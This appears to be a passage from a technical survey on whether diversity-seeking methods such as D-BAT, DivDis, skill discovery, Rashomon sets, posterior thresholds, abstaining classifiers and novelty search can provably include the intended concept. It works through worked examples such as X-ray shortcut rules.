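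Adding hypotheses can't solve this while the disagreement requirement stays in place. By the Plotkin bound, a set of labelings of $n$ inputs can have at most $2n$ members if every pair must disagree on at least half the inputs. For 100 images the limit is 200 hypotheses, while the covering bound requires $6.5 \times 10^{16}$. A set that is near every possible concept must therefore contain many hypotheses that disagree with one another on fewer than half the images, which the requirement forbids.

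### Two losses on a square

Real searches choose among rules rather than picking labelings from a table, and their choice is usually narrower. In Proposition 1, Benoit and colleagues consider a problem small enough to work out exactly which rule each loss selects.

The inputs are points in a square whose coordinates run from $-1$ to 1. To keep the X-ray example, let points right of center be patients with a collapsed lung and points below center be patients with a drain. The training data come from the top left (neither) and the bottom right (both). The intended rule, "right of center", has a vertical boundary, and the drain rule, "below center", has a horizontal one. They agree on all the training data but disagree on the top right (a collapsed lung but no drain) and the bottom left (a drain but no collapsed lung).

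Every available hypothesis is a straight boundary through the center. Those that fit the training data range from horizontal (0°) through the diagonal (45°) to vertical (90°). Benoit and colleagues assume the first hypothesis is the drain rule and ask what D-BAT and a sequential version of DivDis find next.

**At a mix rate of 100%**, all the unlabeled points are in the top right and bottom left. D-BAT looks for a rule that disagrees with the drain rule on all of them. Among the boundaries that fit the training data, only the vertical one does this, so D-BAT recovers the intended rule. DivDis looks for a rule independent of the drain rule, which here means disagreeing with it on half the points. The 45° diagonal cuts both corners in half, so DivDis returns it. The diagonal rule misses half the untreated patients and raises false alarms for half the healthy patients with drains.

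**At a mix rate of 50%**, the unlabeled points fill the whole square. The intended rule now disagrees with the drain rule on exactly half of them, and DivDis finds the intended rule. D-BAT still rewards disagreement on every point, and the only boundary that disagrees everywhere is the reversed drain rule, "flag patients without a drain". This rule is right about every patient in the top right and bottom left, but wrong about every patient in the training data.

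Between these settings, DivDis moves gradually from one answer to the other. For a mix rate $m$ between 0.5 and 1, the angle of its boundary is

$$\beta = 90^\circ - \arctan\left(2 - \frac{1}{m}\right).$$

At $m = 0.75$ the angle is about 56°. The share of unlabeled points that the rule gets wrong is $m - 0.5$, or 25% at that mix rate. Misjudging the mix rate by ten percentage points in this range could therefore add about ten points of error.

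D-BAT's failure at 50% depends on how its loss weights disagreement relative to training mistakes. The proof assumes that all predicted probabilities are exactly 0 or 1, which makes D-BAT's penalty infinite whenever the two rules agree on an unlabeled point. Benoit and colleagues conclude that D-BAT sacrifices its fit to the training data at any weight $\alpha$. But the usual training loss is also logarithmic, so training mistakes would make it infinite too, and a large $\alpha$ is needed for the penalty to outweigh it. If D-BAT had to fit the training data perfectly, as in the argument that motivates it, it would choose the vertical boundary at every mix rate above zero, because no other boundary that fits the data disagrees more with the drain rule. In practice, fitting the training data competes with disagreeing on unlabeled points, and in their image experiments Benoit and colleagues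 found that tuning $\alpha$ did not make up for an unsuitable mix rate.

They also trained classifiers on 500 labeled and 5,000 unlabeled points from the square, and the results matched the proposition. Small neural networks, which can draw curved boundaries, behaved the same way. At mix rates of 75% and 50%, D-BAT's networks misclassified training data. There is no proof for the original DivDis, which trains its heads together. In experiments, it found both the drain rule and the intended rule at 50% and missed the intended rule at 100%.

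### Skills that miss the best policy

A similar gap exists in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to maximize reward. In unsupervised skill discovery, the agent trains before the designers choose a reward. It learns a set of varied policies, called skills, meant to include one that suits whatever reward they choose later. The unknown reward corresponds to the intended concept, and the set contains a solution if some skill is optimal for that reward.

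Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, analyze methods that maximize the mutual information between the skill and the states it visits. (Unlike in DivDis, a high value is desirable here, because it means that the visited states reveal which skill the agent is using.) If $p(z)$ is the probability of using skill $z$, $\rho(s \mid z)$ is the share of time it spends in each state, and $\rho(s)$ is the average over skills, then

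$$I(s; z) = \sum_z p(z)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho(s \mid z) \,\|\, \rho(s)\big).$$

The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when a skill spends its time exactly as the average does, and it grows as the two differ more. Maximizing the sum therefore puts all the probability on the policies farthest from the average.

As an example of what goes wrong, suppose a robot in a three-room environment can follow any of the three policies below or any mixture of them. The numbers are invented.

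| Policy | Time in room A | Time in room B | Time in room C | Divergence from the average of "Mostly A" and "Mostly B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly A | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.46 |
| Mostly B | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.46 |
| Balanced | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.02 |

Using "Mostly A" and "Mostly B" equally often gives mutual information of 0.46. Giving "Balanced" any probability would lower this, because that policy is so close to the average, so the search returns only "Mostly A" and "Mostly B". If the designers then reward time in room C, the best policy is "Balanced", which earns twice as much reward as either skill the search returned.

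Eysenbach and colleagues prove the general result geometrically, treating each policy as a point whose coordinates are the shares of time it spends in each state. The achievable points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Expected reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so some corner of the polytope always achieves the maximum. Every corner is also best for some reward, so a set of skills needs a policy at every corner to include an optimal policy for every reward.

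Maximizing mutual information puts every skill at a corner of the polytope, so each one is optimal for some reward function. But all the skills must be equally far from the average, as "Mostly A" and "Mostly B" are in the example. With $|S|$ states, the average has $|S| - 1$ free coordinates, and the common distance adds one more unknown. Each skill contributes one equation, so $|S|$ skills are enough to fix all the unknowns. Unless extra corners happen to lie at exactly the same distance, the search finds at most $|S|$ different skills, and asking for more produces duplicates. The polytope can have as many as $|A|^{|S|}$ corners, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With ten states and four actions, the search would then find at most ten of up to about a million corners.

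This result is stronger than Proposition 2 in one respect. Benoit and colleagues prove that a bad set can satisfy the disagreement requirement, but a good set might satisfy it too. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that even a perfect optimizer will generally miss some optimal policies, because the objective excludes them. In some of their three-state examples, however, the skills cover all three corners.

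In these methods' favor, they also prove that the average of the skills' state distributions is the best starting point for later learning, if the goal is to minimize the worst-case sum of lost reward and the penalty for moving away from the start. But the proof assumes an idealized learner that can adjust its state distribution directly. The benefit also depends on further training once the reward is known, so it doesn't help designers who can only choose among the finished skills, as in the two-stage plan.

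Simple changes to the objective don't fix the problem. In a counterexample with six corners, adding the agent's actions to the mutual information still covered only three. Practicing a separate reward for each combination of state and action can also miss optimal policies. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) describes a family of newer methods that replace the divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the states are and so favors skills that travel far in different directions. The 2021 theorem doesn't cover this objective, but that doesn't imply that its skills include every optimal policy. In the three-room example, a preference for extremes would still disfavor "Balanced".

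### What inductive bias changes

A good objection to the counting arguments is that they treat every labeling as equally available, while a trained network is much more likely to produce some labelings than others. To reproduce a row of a Hadamard matrix on a shuffled set of X-rays, a network would have to give answers unrelated to what the images show. A search that rarely produces such labelings doesn't need to cover them, and if the intended concept is among the labelings that networks favor, a small set of hypotheses might be enough. On this view, the proofs show that some diverse sets miss the intended concept, but not that training will find those sets.

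Benoit and colleagues tested whether the hypotheses from D-BAT and DivDis really do follow the network's inductive bias. They used the agreement score, which measures how naturally a type of network learns a given labeling. To score a hypothesis $h$, they label a set of images with its answers, train two new networks on them from different starting weights, and compute

$$\text{AS}(h) = \Pr_{x \sim p_T}\big[g_1(x) = g_2(x)\big],$$

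where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the new networks and $x$ is an image that neither has seen. If the labeling follows a pattern that suits the networks, both pick it up and agree on new images. If it is arbitrary, each fills in the gaps in its own way.

In one test, the intended concept divided the ten categories of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five, and the training set contained only images on which a spurious concept gave the same answer as the intended one. The other test used the data set of birds on land and water backgrounds. The researchers also scored a baseline of hypotheses that were right on the training data but random on the target data. None of the networks were pretrained.

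| Source of the labels | CIFAR-10: agreement score | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Birds: agreement score | Birds: worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended concept | 0.83 | 100% | 0.84 | 100% |
| Random on target data | 0.63 | 50% | 0.55 | 50% |
| D-BAT | 0.82 | 60.1% | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| DivDis | 0.81 | 57.3% | 0.91 | 28.9% |

The agreement scores support the reply, because D-BAT and DivDis found labelings that new networks learned about as consistently as the intended concept and far more consistently than random labelings. The pressure to disagree could instead have pushed the hypotheses into arbitrary answers. The result also held for two other network designs on CIFAR-10, where the hypotheses scored between 0.85 and 0.90 and the intended concept scored 0.80 or less.

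The accuracies show how little this guarantees. On CIFAR-10 the hypotheses were only slightly better than guessing, and on the birds their worst-group accuracy was well below 50%. They followed the network's bias to the wrong concept. When Benoit and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, worst-group accuracy on the birds rose to 59.1% for D-BAT and 81.3% for DivDis, but the agreement score was 0.86 for both, slightly lower than before. A high agreement score therefore can't identify the sets that contain the intended concept. (The networks that computed the scores had no pretraining, so the scores don't measure what a pretrained network finds natural.)

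One reason is that networks can consistently learn many different labelings. *Task Discovery* (Atanov, Filatov and colleagues, 2022) searched directly for labelings with high agreement scores and found many that differed from one another and from human categories. It then used them to build training sets on which a discovered labeling matched the human one, and test sets on which the two were opposites. By Benoit and colleagues' account, test accuracy fell from about 80% on an ordinary split to about 20% on these. Atanov and colleagues found that networks trained on such a split still tended to agree with one another on the test images, so the networks had consistently learned a different concept rather than become erratic.

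A set of natural rules can be as bad as the one in Proposition 2. If the pictures in the four-picture collages vary independently in the target data, rules based on the digit, the house number and the clothing would each disagree with the others on about half of the collages. If the intended concept is the vehicle, each rule would also be right about half of the time. All three rules use ordinary visual features that a network could easily learn. A hospital could get the same result with rules based on drains, scanner marks and the patient's position.

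The reply therefore makes success possible without making it certain, and it changes what a guarantee would have to prove. Suppose, as a simplification, that each hypothesis independently has a probability $p$ of landing within the tolerance. The chance that a set of $K$ contains the intended concept is then

$$1 - (1 - p)^K.$$

If hypotheses were random labelings of 100 images and ten errors were allowed, the chance $p$ that one hypothesis matches the intended concept would be about $1.5 \times 10^{-17}$, and no feasible number of hypotheses $K$ would make a match likely. If the network's bias raises $p$ to 10%, 30 hypotheses give a 96% chance of at least one match. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the bias, and $p$ can be high for one concept and close to zero for another.

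Seeking disagreement still stops the search from returning the drain rule 30 times, as the bias alone would. But once the search has found the drain rule, the bias largely determines which of the countless remaining rules comes next. It could be the lung rule or the drain rule with its answers swapped on marked images, since both disagree with the original. Benoit and colleagues found in their image experiments that changing only the network's architecture could turn a successful search into one that did little better than guessing.

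A designer who wants a guarantee therefore has to defend the claim that the network will learn the intended rule rather than another rule that also fits the labels and differs enough from those already found. This claim is specific to the network, its pretraining and the intended concept.

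## Proofs of coverage when the possible concepts are restricted

No set of manageable size can be close to every possible concept, so a proof of coverage must assume that the intended concept belongs to a limited class, such as small decision trees or weighted sums of known features. This assumption makes several guarantees provable, although some are weaker than containment.

### Listing every rule that fits

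Mitchell's version space, the set of all rules in a class that fit the training data, contains the intended concept if the class contains that concept and the labels are correct. But listing the version space's members can be very hard because the class can be very large. A decision tree, for instance, classifies an input by applying yes-or-no tests to its features. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish et al., 2026) cites a count of about $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ trees that apply at most four tests per input and use only 20 available features.

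Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, were the first to list all the near-optimal trees for real data sets. They score each tree $t$ by

$$\text{Obj}(t) = \text{training error of } t + \lambda H_t,$$

where $H_t$ is the number of leaves (the endpoints at which the tree gives its answer) and $\lambda$ is a penalty that favors small trees. Their algorithm, TreeFARMS, finds the best tree and then returns every tree whose score is at most $1 + \epsilon$ times the best score. Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set.

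TreeFARMS can rule out many trees at once instead of checking each one. Suppose $\lambda = 0.01$, $\epsilon = 0.1$, and the best tree has two leaves and no errors. Its score is 0.02, so the cutoff is 0.022. If a half-built tree has two leaves and a finished leaf already misclassifies 0.5% of the training patients, its final score will be at least 0.025, even if the rest of the tree makes no mistakes. The algorithm can therefore discard every way of completing it. This never removes a member of the set, because every discarded tree would score above the cutoff.

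The sets can be very large. On a small benchmark called Monk2, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a method that samples trees from a Bayesian model found 488 distinct trees, and methods that retrain on random subsets of the data found about 20,000, most of them outside the set. On COMPAS, a data set about criminal reoffending, one choice of settings gave a set of $10^{12}$ trees.

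Many of these trees express the same rule in different forms. A tree that splits on the lung and then the drain can give exactly the same answers as one that splits in the opposite order. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 12,785 trees in a smaller COMPAS set but only 2,135 different classifiers.

Selection can be practical even when the set is large. With a trillion candidates, about 510 random target labels are enough to certify that a hypothesis with a perfect score has an error of at most 6%, by the earlier bound.

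The leaf penalty is a more serious problem because it can exclude the intended concept. Suppose the drain rule needs two leaves, but recognizing a collapsed lung requires two separate signs and therefore three leaves. Both trees fit the training data perfectly, so they score 0.02 and 0.03. The cutoff of 0.022 keeps the drain rule and drops the lung rule. In general, if the best tree has $H_0$ leaves and no errors, a perfect tree with $H$ leaves is in the set only if

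$$\epsilon \geq \frac{H}{H_0} - 1,$$

whatever the value of $\lambda$. Here $\epsilon$ would have to be at least 0.5. Designers can set $\lambda$ to zero instead, which keeps every tree up to the depth limit that fits perfectly, but this makes the set much larger.

*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that lists the trees from best to worst, up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS. Designers can stop the search early and still have the best-scoring trees, but when several rules fit the data perfectly, the smallest trees score best. The method also requires yes-or-no features, and finding even one optimal tree is NP-hard, so large problems remain infeasible.

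PRAXIS, a method by Heile and colleagues, gives up the guarantee for speed. It discards a branch if a quick approximate search can't complete it well enough. On a data set with 472 features, it took 35 seconds, compared with more than 34 hours for the exact method of Arslan and colleagues. On 22 data sets with a complete list for comparison, it recovered at least 98% of the list on average. But PRAXIS tends to miss the trees whose branches its quick search completes badly, so this average doesn't mean the intended concept has a 98% chance of being included.

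Some uses don't require a list of every near-optimal model. *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (2026) describes a search for a near-optimal tree under which a proposed decision would miss its target. If there is no such tree, the decision meets its target under every near-optimal tree.

### Covering every weighting of known features

A finite set can also cover infinitely many concepts if they share a linear structure. Suppose a delivery robot's designers know that only speed and quietness matter, but not how much each one matters. The true reward is $w \times \text{speed} + (1-w) \times \text{quietness}$, for some unknown weight $w$ between 0 and 1. The robot has four possible policies, with invented scores:

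| Policy | Speed | Quietness | Reward at weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 10 | $10 - 9w$ |
| Steady | 7 | 7 | $7$ |
| Hurried | 8 | 4 | $4 + 4w$ |
| Fast | 10 | 1 | $1 + 9w$ |

"Careful" is best when $w$ is below 1/3, "Steady" between 1/3 and 2/3, and "Fast" above 2/3. These three policies form a convex coverage set, which means a set that contains an optimal policy for every weighting. If $v(\pi)$ is the list of a policy's feature scores and $\mathbf{w}$ the list of weights, a set $S$ has this property when

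$$\max_{\pi \in S} \mathbf{w} \cdot v(\pi) = \max_{\pi} \mathbf{w} \cdot v(\pi) \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{w}.$$

"Hurried" is never the best policy, even though no other policy beats it on both features. Alternating between "Fast" and "Steady" gives an average speed of 8.5 and an average quietness of 4, which is at least as good as "Hurried" on both, so at any weight at least one of those two policies earns at least as much as "Hurried".

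Designers don't need to compare every policy at every weight. If they have a planner that finds the best policy for a given weight, they can build the set as follows:

1. Find the best policies at $w = 0$ and $w = 1$. These are "Careful" and "Fast".
2. Find the weight at which the two earn the same. At $w = 1/2$, both earn 5.5.
3. Find the best policy at that weight. "Steady" earns 7, so add it to the set.
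4. Repeat at the new ties, $w = 1/3$ and $w = 2/3$. No policy earns more than 7 at either weight, so stop.

The set of policies is complete because each policy's reward is a straight line in $w$. The best achievable reward at each $w$ is the highest of these lines, which makes it a convex curve. A convex curve never rises above the straight line joining two of its points in the interval between them. The line for "Careful" joins the curve's points at $w = 0$ and $w = 1/3$, so "Careful" is optimal everywhere between them. The same argument covers "Steady" and "Fast", so solving five planning problems is enough for infinitely many possible rewards. If the planner falls short of the best reward by at most 0.2 at each tested weight, the finished set also falls short by at most 0.2 at any weight.

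Skill discovery based on mutual information has no such guarantee, since it keeps only policies equally far from the average. But the number of policies needed for complete coverage can grow exponentially with the number of features. If every state counts as a separate feature, the set may need a policy for every corner of the polytope that Eysenbach and colleagues describe.

The guarantee also depends on the reward being a weighted sum. Suppose each of the four policies gets the same scores on every delivery, and customers want the fastest robot with a quietness score of at least 4. "Hurried" is then the best policy, but the set doesn't include it. The guarantee can also fail if a feature is missing. If two policies both score 7 on speed and quietness but one of them blocks a fire exit, the set may keep either one.

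### Keeping every hypothesis above a posterior threshold

Another approach is to give each hypothesis a prior probability, update it on the data, and drop only the hypotheses whose posterior probability becomes very low. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies this approach to imitating a human demonstrator. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies it to estimating the risk that an AI system's action will cause harm.

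Let $P_t(i)$ be the posterior probability of hypothesis $i$ after $t$ observations, and let $p_i(z)$ be the probability that $i$ gives to the next observation $z$. Bayes' rule updates the posterior to

$$P_{t+1}(i) = \frac{P_t(i)\, p_i(z)}{\sum_j P_t(j)\, p_j(z)}.$$

Write $*$ for the true hypothesis and define $W_t = 1/P_t(*)$, which is large when the truth looks unlikely. Since the true hypothesis generates the data, the expected value of $W$ after the next observation is

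$$\sum_z p_*(z) \, \frac{\sum_j P_t(j)\, p_j(z)}{P_t(*)\, p_*(z)} \;\leq\; W_t \sum_j P_t(j) \sum_z p_j(z) = W_t.$$

The factor $p_*(z)$ cancels, and the remaining probabilities add up to 1. So $W$ doesn't rise on average, although it can rise by chance.

Bengio and colleagues compare $W$ to the price of a stock that no investor can expect to profit from. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.01 and the designers drop any hypothesis whose posterior falls below 0.0005. The price then starts at 100, and the designers drop the truth only if it rises above 2,000. An investor who buys at 100 and plans to sell at 2,000 must reach that price at most 5% of the time, or the plan would make money on average. The mathematical form of this argument is Ville's inequality. For a threshold $\alpha$, it gives

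$$\Pr[\text{the truth is ever dropped}] \leq \frac{\alpha}{P_0(*)} = \frac{0.0005}{0.01} = 5\%.$$

The set never has more than 2,000 members, because 2,000 posteriors of 0.0005 already add up to 1. The bound holds simultaneously at all times, and the observations don't have to be independent.

Both papers use a slightly larger set, which contains every hypothesis whose posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of itself and all higher-ranked hypotheses. This includes everything above the plain threshold, since the combined posterior is at most 1. The set still has at most $1/\alpha$ members, because the $n$th-ranked hypothesis has at most $1/n$ of the combined posterior of the top $n$.

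The main drawback comes from the prior. Designers don't know which hypothesis is true, so they have to guess a lower limit on its prior. If the prior halves with every extra bit of description, a concept that takes 40 bits to describe has a prior of about $10^{-12}$. Keeping the 5% guarantee then requires a threshold so low that the set could have 22 trillion members. Bengio and colleagues also list efficient estimation of the posteriors as an open problem.

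The posterior also can't separate hypotheses that predict the same observations. If the lung rule and the drain rule give the same label to every training X-ray, each X-ray multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays at its prior value. Suppose the lung rule has a prior of 1% and the drain rule 4%, and the training data rule out everything else. Their posteriors become 20% and 80%, and more training data of the same kind won't change them. The lung rule therefore won't be dropped, but the data don't help anyone choose it over the drain rule.

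Bengio and colleagues discuss the same problem for a system that learns from records of harm. "Harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" predict the same data as long as the records are accurate, so both theories are likely to pass a low enough threshold. But if the recording process fails, the data favor "harm was recorded". The guarantee then no longer applies to "harm occurred", because that theory doesn't describe the process that generated the data.

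### What ACE's loss guarantees

Daniels and colleagues prove a weaker result for ACE, which trains its heads to disagree on a few selected unlabeled images. They call a loss "proper" if the true concepts achieve its lowest possible value, and they prove that, for two concepts, ACE's loss is proper if and only if the lower bound for each disagreement group is no higher than the group's true share of the target data.

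The loss can't be negative, so the true concepts minimize it if they bring it to zero. Suppose ACE selects one image per group from a batch of ten that includes three images with only a collapsed lung and one with only a drain. If the heads follow the true concepts, they give probability 1 to the correct group for all four images. ACE therefore selects a correct image for each group, and its pseudo-labels match the heads' predictions, so the loss is zero. If ACE had to select two drain-only images, one would come from outside the group, and the true concepts would have a positive loss.

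The minimum is far from unique, however. On ten images with a quota of one per group, any two hypotheses reach zero target loss if each of them flags at least one image that the other doesn't. Two hypotheses can label ten images in $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ ways, and the number that meet this condition is

$$4^{10} - 2 \times 3^{10} + 2^{10} = 931{,}502.$$

In the earlier ten-image example, only 1,890 of these pairs include the lung rule, which flags six images. The drain rule and its swapped version also reach zero, since they disagree on every image and in both directions. Setting the quotas to the true numbers, three and one, still leaves 456,067 pairs. A flexible enough network could produce any of these pairs while fitting the training labels.

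Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum can be arbitrarily far from the true concepts. An ordinary training loss with no disagreement term is also proper, because the true concepts fit the source labels perfectly. Training may also fail to reach a minimum, since gradient descent doesn't search every possibility. Propriety does rule out losses that penalize the true concepts, as the DivDis and D-BAT losses do at all but one mix rate each.

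Restricting the possible concepts would turn ACE's result into a coverage guarantee. If the only possible rules were "lung", "drain", "both" and "either", then "lung" and "drain" would be the only pair in which each rule flags a patient that the other doesn't. A search that checked every pair would therefore return that pair, which includes the intended concept. But a hospital could also cover the intended concept by listing all four rules, without a search.

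### Predicting only where the rules agree

Designers who can't tell which rule is right can sometimes avoid choosing one. A selective classifier answers only when every rule that fits the training data gives the same answer, and otherwise abstains. If the intended concept is among those rules, every answer the classifier gives is correct.

In the hospital example, the four rules agree on the 60% of target patients who have both a collapsed lung and a drain, or neither. The classifier answers correctly for these patients and refers the other 40%, including every dangerous untreated case, to a radiologist. But a classifier that uses only the "drain" and "both" rules refers just 10% of patients and labels every untreated patient healthy, because those two rules agree that an image without a drain is healthy. Agreement among the rules is a safe guide only if the intended concept is one of them.

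When the training and target distributions are the same, the share of inputs on which the classifier abstains can fall quickly as data accumulate. In *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017) keep every rule whose training error is close to the lowest, and the classifier answers only when all these rules agree. With high probability, the best rule in the class is among them, so the classifier matches that rule whenever it answers.

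The cost depends on how widely similar rules can disagree. For a rule $f$, take all the rules that differ from it on at most a share $r$ of inputs, and let $\Delta(r)$ be the share of inputs on which any two of them disagree. The disagreement coefficient is the largest value of

$$\frac{\Delta(r)}{r}$$

for $r$ above a chosen minimum. Suppose each rule flags patients whose measurement is above some cutoff. Rules within 0.1% of $f$ have slightly higher or lower cutoffs, so they disagree on at most 0.2% of patients, and the coefficient is 2. If the class contains every possible labeling, even rules that differ from $f$ on a tiny share of inputs can each pick a different share. Together they can disagree about everything, so the classifier may never answer on new inputs.

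These abstention rates don't carry over to the X-rays, where the target distribution is different. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove a guarantee that allows any target distribution. They assume that the intended concept belongs to a class of limited complexity and that the right answer for each input stays the same. Complexity here means the VC dimension $d$, the size of the largest group of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

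1. Train a classifier $h$ on the labeled data.
2. Search the class for a rule that agrees with $h$ on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the unlabeled target inputs.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat with the remaining inputs until there is no such rule.

Suppose $h$ is the drain rule. The search might find the "either" rule and reject patients with only a collapsed lung, then find the "both" rule and reject patients with only a drain. The remaining answers are all correct, even though the search never found the lung rule. D-BAT looks for similar disagreements but treats the rule it finds as a candidate for the right answer, whereas Rejectron uses the rule only to decide which patients to reject.

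The proof relies on the intended concept being a member of the class. If $h$ still made many errors on the accepted target inputs, the intended concept would agree with $h$ on the training data but disagree with it on many of those inputs, so the search would have continued. Rejectron also rejects few inputs from the source distribution, because each rule it finds agrees with $h$ on the training data. With $n$ labeled and $n$ unlabeled examples, the error rate on target data plus the rejection rate on source data is at most about $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

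The rejection rate can be much higher on target data than on source data, but it is at most the source rate plus the total variation distance between the two distributions, which ranges from 0 to 1. If half of the hospital's training patients have both a collapsed lung and a drain and the other half have neither, this distance is 0.4, which matches the 40% of patients whom the four-rule classifier refers. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that rejections can also fall unevenly on different groups. In this example they fall on untreated patients, for whom a delay could be dangerous.

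The methods based on posteriors also abstain. Suppose one retained policy recommends restaurant A 70% of the time and B 30%, while another splits evenly. Cohen and colleagues' imitator recommends each restaurant with the lower of its two probabilities, 50% for A and 30% for B, and asks the demonstrator the remaining 20% of the time. In a simulated travel agency with about half a million possible policies, it asked the demonstrator about 487 times on average over 32,768 steps. No clients quit, which they would have done if the recommendations clearly hadn't suited them.

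Bengio and colleagues instead block an action if any retained theory gives it too high a chance of harm. In their experiment, the system blocked almost every action when the threshold for keeping theories was very low. It rarely caused harm but also earned little reward.

### When the intended concept is outside the class

Each result depends on something that the designers have to know in advance:

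| Method | What designers must know | Guarantee | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing all good trees | Features, size limits and a score cutoff that admit the intended concept | The list contains it | Every listed tree makes the same error |
| Convex coverage set | Every feature that matters, and that the reward is a weighted sum | The set has an optimal policy for every weighting | The best policy may be missing |
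| Posterior threshold | A class that includes the truth, and a lower limit on its prior | The set keeps the truth with a chosen probability | The data can favor a worse hypothesis |
| ACE's loss | Lower bounds on how often the concepts disagree in each direction | The true concepts reach the minimum, as many others may | The loss penalizes the true concepts |
| Abstention | A class that includes the intended concept | Few errors on accepted inputs | All the rules agree on a wrong answer |

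A class that contains only an approximation of the intended concept may not be enough to guarantee coverage. Suppose the class includes the drain rule and a crude lung rule that misclassifies 2% of patients, both in the training data and elsewhere. The crude rule would satisfy containment at a 5% tolerance. But the drain rule makes no errors on the training data, so with enough examples the crude rule's posterior falls below any fixed threshold. The bound from Ville's inequality doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to the hypothesis that generates the data.

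Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin where the only two theories with any prior probability are that it lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands heads 30% of the time. The posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

Methods that abstain can still work when the class contains only an approximation of the intended concept, provided designers know how good the approximation is. Goldwasser and colleagues extend their result to classes whose best member has an error of at most $\eta$ on both distributions. No algorithm can then guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$. For the crude lung rule, this limit is roughly 14%, up to a constant factor.

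The training data may not show that the class is too narrow. If the hospital's features describe drains but not lungs, every rule that fits could be a version of the drain rule. An abstaining classifier would then answer for every target patient and be wrong about 40% of them, despite perfect training accuracy. If the hospital adds lungs to the features, the classifier uses the four rules, abstains on 40% of patients, and makes no errors. If it also adds scanner marks, the class includes a version of the drain rule with its answers swapped on marked images. Since every target image has a mark, the drain rule and the swapped version disagree about every patient, and the classifier never answers.

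## What has been proved about filling a behavior space

Guarantees for restricted classes require designers to know what kind of concept they want. Novelty search and MAP-Elites could find the intended concept without that knowledge, but only if the search fills the whole behavior space with a reasonable amount of computation and the full archive includes the concept. Researchers have proved that a search can fill the space for some simple problems, but a full archive can still lack the intended concept.

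### Does novelty search sample behaviors uniformly?

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx assert in *Novelty search* (2019) that, in the long run, novelty search behaves like uniform random search in the behavior space. This would be valuable because a search can't choose behaviors directly. If the descriptor is a classifier's predictions on ten X-rays, uniform search would produce each of the 1,024 possible prediction patterns equally often, even if nearly all random genomes gave the drain rule's pattern.

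The idea is plausible because novelty scores are lower in crowded regions. If most candidates behave like the drain rule, selection favors the others until that region is less crowded. But this reasoning assumes that mutations can reach the sparse regions and that the search keeps a record of the behaviors it has already found. It also doesn't show how long the process takes.

Doncieux and colleagues support their claim with a model and check its consistency on one classic experiment, which provides evidence but not proof. In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, the same three researchers and a fourth write that novelty search "has been shown" to tend toward uniform sampling. Qian, Xue and Wang (2024) more cautiously call this a hypothesis in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*.

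The 2020 paper adds some related evidence from a toy problem, a maze and a simulated robot arm. The researchers produced thousands of mutated offspring from the candidates novelty search had found, then measured what share of the cells the offspring reached and how evenly they were spread. Both measures rose and stayed high. However, the evenness measure ignores cells that no offspring reached. Offspring spread equally over 25 of 2,500 cells would get the maximum score for evenness while reaching only 1% of the space.

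The claim therefore applies at most to reachable behaviors. Suppose a hospital evolves only the last layer of a network, and the fixed features below it don't detect collapsed lungs. Novelty search could then sample every reachable behavior uniformly without producing the lung rule.

Uniformity also depends on how the search measures distance. Salehi and colleagues (2022) ran novelty search without an archive on a behavior space shaped like a spiral. With straight-line distance, points near the center got lower novelty scores because neighboring turns of the spiral are close together. The search covered the whole space only with geodesic distance, which follows the curve. Keeping an archive may also make coverage more uniform, as earlier comparisons discussed by Salehi and colleagues (2021) suggest.

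### What an archive can cover

A set of points is an $\varepsilon$-cover of a space if every point in the space is closer than $\varepsilon$ to some member of the set. Suppose a search adds a candidate to its novelty archive only if the candidate's behavior is at least $\varepsilon$ from every behavior already there, and continues until no reachable candidate qualifies. The archive is then an $\varepsilon$-cover of the reachable behaviors, because any uncovered behavior would still qualify.

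Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, built such an archive for strings of 16 bits with $\varepsilon = 4$. It has 478 strings, any two of which differ in at least four bits. If each string stands for a classifier's predictions on 16 X-rays, every possible labeling of those X-rays agrees with some archived string on at least 13 of them. By the sphere-covering bound, any set with this property needs at least 95 strings, so the random search used about five times the lower bound.

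This guarantees coverage, but the result doesn't carry over easily to classifiers. Bowman and Grindrod mutated the strings directly, whereas a hospital would mutate network weights and might be unable to change one prediction without changing others. The bound also grows with sample size and is already unmanageable for 100 X-rays with ten errors allowed. Even with the 16-bit strings, the last few members became increasingly hard to find, and Bowman and Grindrod recommend checking the remaining possibilities exhaustively instead of continuing to mutate.

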